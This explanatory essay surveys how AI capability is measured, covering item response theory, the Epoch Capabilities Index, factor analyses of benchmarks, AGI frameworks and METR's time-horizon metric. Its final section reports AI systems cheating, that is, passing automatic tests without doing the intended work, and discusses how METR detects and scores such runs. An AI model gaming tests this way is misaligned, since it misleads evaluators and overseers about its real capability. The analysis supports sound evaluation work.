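Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

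A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Suppose Ann and Ben each get half of their questions right, but their classmates, who answered both sets, got 80% of Ann's questions right and only 30% of Ben's. Ann and Ben have the same percentage score, but IRT gives Ben the higher ability because his questions were harder.

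More complex models give each question a slope, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. If the slope is 2, raising ability from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above raises the chance of success from 12% to 88%. If the slope is 0.5, the chance rises only from 38% to 62%, so the answer is weaker evidence of ability. A negative slope means that stronger test-takers do worse on the question, and is often a sign of a wrong answer key. Some models also allow for guessing, so that the chance of success on a question with four options never falls below 25%.

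IRT also shows why a saturated test gives imprecise estimates of ability. For questions with a slope of 1, the standard error of an ability estimate is 1/√(Σ p(1 − p)), where p is the test-taker's chance of success on each question. With a hundred questions, the standard error is 0.2 units if the chance of success on each is 50%, but 0.71 units if it is 98%. At 98%, reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take nearly 1,300 questions.

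### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI uses their approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty.

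On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, because ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so the two models are 3 units apart. A model that scored 99.3% would be 3 units above the 88% model, so a gap of 11 percentage points near the ceiling represents the same difference in capability as the 61-point gap between the first two models.

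Overlapping results can link models that never took the same test. Suppose that three models have these scores:

| | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

If both slopes are 1 and P's difficulty is 0, the old model is at −1 and the middle model is at 2. The middle model's 12% on Q puts it 2 units below Q's difficulty, so Q is at 4. The new model is 1 unit above Q's difficulty, at 5, which is 6 units ahead of the old model. The formula also predicts the missing scores: 99.3% for the new model on P and 0.7% for the old model on Q.

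These estimates depend on the middle model's scores. If a bad prompt had lowered its score on Q from 27% to 12%, Q's true difficulty would be 3 and the new model's true position would be 4. In practice, the slopes are unknown too. If Q's slope were 2, the new model would be at 3.5. Several models need to take both tests before anyone can estimate the slopes or notice a bad result, so Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They still had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

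Their method uses no information about release dates or computing power, so it does not assume the steady rise in capability that they found. The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

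Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores, which let them include many benchmarks that don't publish results for each question. However, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would make it count about twice as much, without adding any new data. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and the curve is nearly flat at low scores.

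Perfect scores cause a similar problem. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. At slope 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while replacing it with 99.9% puts the model 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the current index. The problem could grow as more models score 100% on more benchmarks.

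The index also reflects biases in its data. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, open-weight models are further behind the best closed models than the index suggests.

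### Index values and the trend

Each model in this table held the record when it came out.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last value comes from Stewart, who gives GPT-6 Astra's 169 as the previous record. The others come from Epoch AI's analysis, which uses data from 1 September 2026. In that analysis, the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

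Weaker evidence of a speed-up already existed in 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But on simulated histories without any acceleration, their method reported one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the increase at 90%, also in April 2024. Records since then have stayed close to the faster trend, so a false alarm now looks much less likely. These findings don't establish whether equal steps on the index mean equal gains in anything else.

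Fable 5.2 may be the start of another acceleration. When it came out, the trend predicted a record of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, and its score is at the upper edge of that interval. Stewart cautions that this is one data point.

Small differences on the index mean little. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval ran from 159 to 166, which covers the estimates for several rivals. Lee initially gave GPT-6 Astra 166, three points below its later value, a difference equal to about eleven weeks of progress at the current rate. A model's score can change when new results arrive, even if its own results haven't changed. In November, Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable different capability values are instead of finding a single best fit. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty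 estimates. For example, Stewart gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The choice of benchmarks seems to matter little for broad comparisons. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses an index built from other benchmarks and reports that it has a correlation of 0.95 with Epoch's index across 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, found that two of its main results kept the same direction when it used Artificial Analysis' index instead. However, a high correlation is easier to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, and two highly correlated indices could still rank the top two models differently.

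### Is one number enough?

Epoch's formula predicts that a more capable model will do better on every benchmark, so it treats any reversal in the order of two models as error. The formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25.

Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models recognise places from pictures, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed essentially the same data and found a second dimension, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he named "Claudiness".

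Epoch AI therefore also publishes indices for particular fields. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on the mathematics index, a record at the time, but 164 on the software engineering index, below Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematics score of 170 means that Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with an overall index of 170.

A single number would be easier to defend if one underlying ability explained most of the differences between models. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed such an ability in people. He found that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and attributed this to general intelligence. Psychologists now use factor analysis to look for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. A general factor is one that affects scores on all the tests.

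*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarises several studies that looked for such factors in language models. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60. The number of factors found depends partly on the models and tests, and partly on the rule for deciding when a factor is big enough to count.

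Even a strong general factor doesn't prove that models have one general ability. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate because each draws on many of the same small, unrelated skills. Suppose there are 100 such skills, all equally important, and each test uses 80 of them picked at random. Two tests will share 64 skills on average, which gives a correlation of about 64/80, or 0.8. That is as high as the correlations among AI benchmarks, even though the example includes no general ability.

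Model size is another possible cause of the agreement between tests. Ilić and Gignac's general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of size. As Zhu explains, Kearns used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where an ordinary factor analysis found one factor that closely followed model size and accounted for 72% of the variation the tests had in common. Kearns then estimated how much of each score could be expected from the model's size and analysed the rest. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the agreement, but much of it remains.

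Developers also tend to train on similar data and adopt each other's methods, so each new generation of models improves at many things at once. Some of the correlation between benchmarks may instead come from a shared scoring format, as in Desai and colleagues' results. Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. The cause may not matter much for an index that only summarises scores, but it matters a lot for predicting what happens when a developer trains a model heavily in one field. The gains should spread to other fields if the correlation reflects a real general ability, but they may not if it comes from model size.

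### Two tests that disagree

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work. Zhu used Artificial Analysis results from 6 July 2026 to test whether these economic benchmarks measure anything that one general score would miss. Twelve benchmarks had enough data, and four were economic, including Terminal-Bench and GDPval, which covers professional tasks. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations (a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance.

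The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor in a structural test. With each of the 12 benchmarks counted as one unit of variation, the strongest component of the scores accounted for 9.53 units, or 79%. The second accounted for only 0.91, less than the 1.57 that a second component could reach in random data of the same size, so only one factor passed the test.

Release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor, so Zhu removed the effect of date from every score and repeated the analysis. When Zhu set the number of factors to three, the first accounted for 59.6% of the shared variation, down from 74.5%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15 that Zhu had specified, but the estimate was too uncertain for the difference to matter much. There was still no separate economic factor.

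A predictive test, however, favoured several factors over a single average. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The models' average score explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but probably not due to chance, and it held with two to five factors.

The tests can disagree because a pattern may be too weak to count as a factor among 96 configurations and still improve predictions. The improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted the data best. Decision-tree methods predicted better with a single score. Extra factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. So the scores probably contain more information than one number can hold, but there is little evidence that the economic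 benchmarks are special. The prediction for each economic benchmark could also use the other three, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test.

One index is probably enough for choosing between models released a year apart. It is less useful for choosing between this month's best models, because much of what it measures is general progress over time, which those models share.

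### Ten cognitive domains

An alternative to a single scale is a profile with a separate score for each ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses one to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis of human test results. Each of ten domains is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

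| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile shows that none of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from long-term memory or speed. GPT-5 also got all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, long before models could solve famous open problems, so full marks mean only that a system has reached the level of a well-educated adult.

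Adding up the domain scores brings back the problems of a single number. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the domains equally. A system that can't retain anything new between sessions loses only 10 points, and Reynolds doubts that it deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also looks for an alternative to the simple average. One option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so strength in one domain can't make up for a complete failure in another. But it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, which hides the progress between them.

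Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth. Because they publish the scores for each domain, anyone who prefers other weights can recalculate the total. If storing new memories counted for half of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32% instead of 57%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the proposal with fixing its domains in advance, using a theory that predates the dispute about AI. This stops a developer from dropping domains where its system does badly. But someone still has to adapt the human tests to machines and choose the weights, and the paper says those choices should be disclosed. It also notes that covering ten domains doesn't test whether a system can cope with unfamiliar conditions.

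The domains reflect how abilities vary among people, and abilities may vary differently among machines. GPT-5, for example, writes fluently but scores zero for storing memories, which would be extremely unusual in a person. Researchers can still use the domains to compare a machine with an educated adult, but the domains may not be the most natural way to divide up the machine's abilities.

### Levels of AGI

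In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) rate systems by performance and generality. Above "No AI", their levels are Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A system can reach a level in one narrow field or across a wide range of mental tasks. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman in its narrow field, and ChatGPT as only Emerging as a general system.

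These levels are easier to interpret than an index of 174, but Morris and colleagues did not provide a test for assigning them. A system reaches a general level by performing at that level on most tasks, so its level depends on what "most" means. Suppose system A is an expert at 51 of 100 tasks and no better than an unskilled person at the rest, while system B is competent at all 100. If "most" means more than half, A is Expert and B is Competent, so A ranks higher. If it means 90%, A is Emerging and B ranks higher.

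Morris and colleagues deliberately left the list of tasks open. They argued that nobody could list everything a general intelligence might do, and that an AGI benchmark would have to keep adding new tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but people who accept it can still disagree about the level of every current model.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the questions instead of the models. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands on dimensions such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these dimensions to choose small samples of test questions, and describes how GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on every dimension.

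A question about the right dose of medicine for a child might rate 4 for applied science, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for spatial reasoning. A model's results on many rated questions show roughly what level it can handle on each dimension. If a model usually succeeds up to level 4 on applied science but only up to level 1 on quantitative reasoning, it will probably get the dose wrong, and the likely reason is that the question requires level 2 quantitative reasoning.

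IRT can't estimate a question's difficulty until test-takers have answered it, but a rater can apply a rubric to a new question. The ratings can therefore help predict success on tasks that no model has tried. They also show what a benchmark requires in practice. A supposed reasoning test is mislabelled if its questions rate 4 for knowledge and 1 for logical reasoning.

The ratings are the weak point. People designed the rubrics, and a question that seems demanding to a person may be easy for a machine, or the reverse. The rater in *Scales++* was a 2024 model, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and it may misjudge what a research problem requires. Zhou and colleagues can reply that a rater doesn't have to solve a problem to recognise what it demands, and that inaccurate ratings would produce poor predictions. Predictions are a fair test of the ratings, but accurate predictions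 on ordinary questions would not show that the ratings also work for problems at the limit of what the best models can do.

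## Task length as a measure: the time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to understand than an index value of 174 for someone who doesn't know the index, because it is measured in the hours a skilled person would need for a job. Like Epoch AI, METR fits a curve to many successes and failures. But METR measures each task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the AI scores themselves.

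### From timed people to a curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person took two hours and another took eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

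An AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve, like those in item response theory, to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's time horizon, and β is the slope, which reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference between their logarithms is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

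A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the system's actual results most probable. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR stops large families of variants from dominating by weighting each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size (METR, March 2026). Sixteen variants therefore count as four tasks. To get a margin of error, METR draws many random samples of its families, tasks and attempts, and recalculates the horizon for each.

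Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by about 45%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39/0.6 is 2.3. The system therefore reaches 80% on tasks 2.3 doublings shorter than 10 hours, or about 2 hours.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
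| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

This system would fail a fifth of two-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be three minutes. A system with the same 50% horizon of 10 hours but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 4.5 hours, so two systems with equal 50% horizons can differ a lot in reliability. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons. Measuring 99% horizons accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

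### What a horizon does not mean

In a 10-hour horizon, the ten hours are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the system spends on it. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A task that takes a person five minutes counts as a five-minute task even if the system spends a whole weekend on it.

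A system cannot get a longer time horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complicated program, each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

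The people METR times also start without background knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who has maintained a program for years might need one hour to fix a bug that takes a contractor eight, and METR would call it an eight-hour task. Time horizons would be shorter if METR timed experienced insiders instead.

Most systems, including GPT-5, tend to pass or fail a given task consistently, so the 50% doesn't mean that a system succeeds half the time on every task of that length. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all passes or all failures, compared with the about 60% expected if every attempt were independent and had the success rate that the curve predicts. Running a system eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

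### From minutes to a working week

METR published its first estimates in March 2025. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best systems, had a horizon of just under an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. It then estimated new horizons for 14 models, including these:

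| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | 95% interval on revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

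The estimates for old models fell and those for new ones rose, so progress looked faster even though the models had not changed. For models released since 2023, the doubling time went from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though that calculation used the original figures for the three oldest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks passed its quality checks.

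In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra calls the forecast much too conservative but warns against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 had passed so many of the others. Ordinary benchmarks have the same saturation problem. When a system fails very few tasks, its horizon is clearly long but can't be estimated precisely.

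On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks took longer than 30 hours.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times under the original estimate of a doubling every seven months.

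Fourteen months earlier, David Rein had said that METR would be a lot more concerned once the time horizon reached a working week. That is also the top of the 15-to-40-hour range that Cotra had thought likely for the end of 2026. But if the reported figure is the usual 50% horizon, the models still fail about half of such tasks. The figure also covers only work that METR can score clearly.

### Tasks that need judgement

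The November report also covered work without a definite right answer. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models judged the arguments less well than people did.

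Models have improved at designing evaluations, though. A year earlier, METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and it rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the report that none of the designs were useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to want to use it.

The difference between the two kinds of task probably arises because METR's main tasks need a program that can score them, and reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answers. So the time horizon mostly measures the work that developers can most easily train models to do. A doubling time of 3.6 months on such work doesn't measure how fast models are getting better at choosing a research direction. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks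 to remain difficult to establish.

### The shape of the curve

For the strongest systems, the horizon depends heavily on the statistical model. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation made every curve slightly too shallow. METR's correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

The logistic curve can also make a better system look worse. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The
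curve implies that a strong system will almost never fail a very easy task, so even a few such failures make the best-fitting curve much shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

METR therefore tried about ten other methods of estimating the time horizon. One allowed every system a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however easy. Another averaged the success rates on tasks of similar length, without using a formula. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system best predicted the results that METR had held back. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at a 50% success rate and 2 at 80%. These differences are well within the official margin of error, which for recent models is often a factor of two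 in both directions.

The 80% horizons are less trustworthy than the 50% ones. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) admits that it added the 80% horizons almost as an afterthought. METR's formula has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, and a system's 80% horizon can fall when the system improves on its hardest tasks.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes the much stronger criticism that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and hard ones lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. Moss argues that METR's figures ignore this effect because they apply to a task of typical difficulty for its length. But METR also averaged success rates directly, which requires no assumption about how much difficulty varies.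 A tenfold error should have shown up in that comparison, yet for Opus 4.6 METR's methods differed only about twofold. Moss also says that the correction would lower the whole trend but change forecasts by no more than about a year.

The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to 7.2, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Four research-engineering tasks, out of 228 tasks in total, account for most of this drop. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts at these four, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. METR thinks the results are probably genuine, because Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks and Opus 4.6 is good at similar tasks elsewhere.

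### Errors in the human times

METR's formula treats human times as exact, but people vary widely in how long they take on the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Estimates matter most for the longest tasks, because in Time Horizon 1.1 METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

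Random errors in these times are likely to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose ten tasks would each take a typical expert eight hours, but METR mistakenly lists some at four hours and others at twenty. The ones listed at twenty hours will be among the longest in the collection, and a system that passes them will get credit for twenty-hour work. METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but the right reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

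Leaving out failed human attempts biases horizons in the opposite direction. If one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up after eight, METR's method counts it as a three-hour task, which is surely too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in November and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the margins of error on horizons by 14%.

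ErnestScribbler also considered an error that affects every task alike. If everyone METR timed had been unusually slow, by an amount typical of the differences between people, all the horizons would be too long by a factor of 2.3, or too short by the same factor if everyone had been unusually fast.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor doesn't affect it. If horizons of one, two and four hours should be two, four and eight, the horizon still doubles twice in the same period. The growth rate changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons grow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

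So the rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. A claim that horizons have roughly doubled every few months can be right even if nobody knows whether the latest system's horizon is 20 hours or 60.

### Does longer mean harder?

Even if human times were measured perfectly, they could be a poor guide to what AI systems find difficult. METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty partly from which systems had solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

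The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI systems was close to a straight line overall, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. A small improvement could therefore take a system from failing most two-minute tasks to passing most thirty-minute ones. On METR's chart, an increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold, but the second was a much bigger advance.

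To check that their curve was not just fitting noise, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their two models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The flat stretch may also help explain why the estimated horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when METR revised its tasks. The straight and bent curves nearly coincided for the strongest systems, so this criticism affects the chart's earlier points more than its latest ones.

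Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of the systems' ability at METR's tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. The formula can't have produced it, because neither their calculations nor METR's use release dates.

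The finding is a reason for caution about the newest results. METR's data stopped at tasks of about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If tasks of 40 and 400 hours are about equally hard for AI systems, horizons could jump from 40 to 400 hours with little improvement in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while systems keep getting better. A chart based on METR's assumption would not show which of these had happened.

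Outside software, the link between time and difficulty can be weak. Kwa and Cheng of METR looked at other fields in 2025 and, as Nguyen and Fithian recount, found little correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. This may be because a person needs two hours to watch a two-hour film, however simple the question about it. In 2026, Mertens and colleagues found that human time was also a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of tasks from the labour market. Those fields could still have a single scale of difficulty, but hours of human work may be a poor measure of it.

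Even in fields where time predicts success, horizons vary greatly from one field to another. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Quoting one horizon as "how long AI can work" is therefore misleading, even if it is accurate for software.

A method called BRIDGE reverses the inference and estimates human completion times from AI models' results. This could be useful for tasks so long that hiring people to do them would be too expensive. But its accuracy depends on how closely human time tracks difficulty for AI models. Two tasks that are equally hard for the models might take a person 2 minutes and 30 minutes respectively, and the models' results would not show the difference.

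### What people take the graph to show

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, January 2026) describes how widely the chart had spread. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and a Google DeepMind engineer wrote that it was many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter. Researchers and businesspeople kept posting it online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

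METR says in its FAQ that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human times are those of people new to a project, the tasks come mostly from software, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR adds that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

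These caveats are a good answer to the charge that METR oversells its results, but a weaker one to complaints about the graph's influence, because most people who see a screenshot of it won't read the caveats. Readers are likely to think of a human job when they see an axis marked in hours of human work. A benchmark score of 85% is vaguer, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for an amount of human work.

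### Cheating as a scoring problem

AI systems sometimes pass a task's automatic test without doing the intended work. METR looks for these runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding whether to change the score. These decisions can affect the time horizon estimate more than any other part of the calculation.

Suppose a system makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 8, cheats in 8 and fails in 4. With a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, those results are compatible with three very different horizons:

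| Treatment of the 8 cheating runs | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 8 of 12 (67%) | 36 hours |
| Count them as successes | 16 of 20 (80%) | 79 hours |

The second and third horizons are longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1, so they depend entirely on extrapolating the curve. If counting the cheating runs as successes also flattened the curve to a slope of 0.4, the last figure would be 177 hours. Cheating matters more as systems improve, because it affects the longest tasks most, and there are few other results at those lengths to constrain the curve.

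None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as success is the hardest to defend, since the system didn't do the work. Counting it as failure suits a customer who wants finished work, but it may understate capability, because a system that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. The conditional analysis of capability supports leaving these runs out, since they were not attempts at the task. But systems may be more likely to cheat on tasks they can't do, in which case the remaining runs would come mostly from easier tasks and the estimated horizon would be too long.

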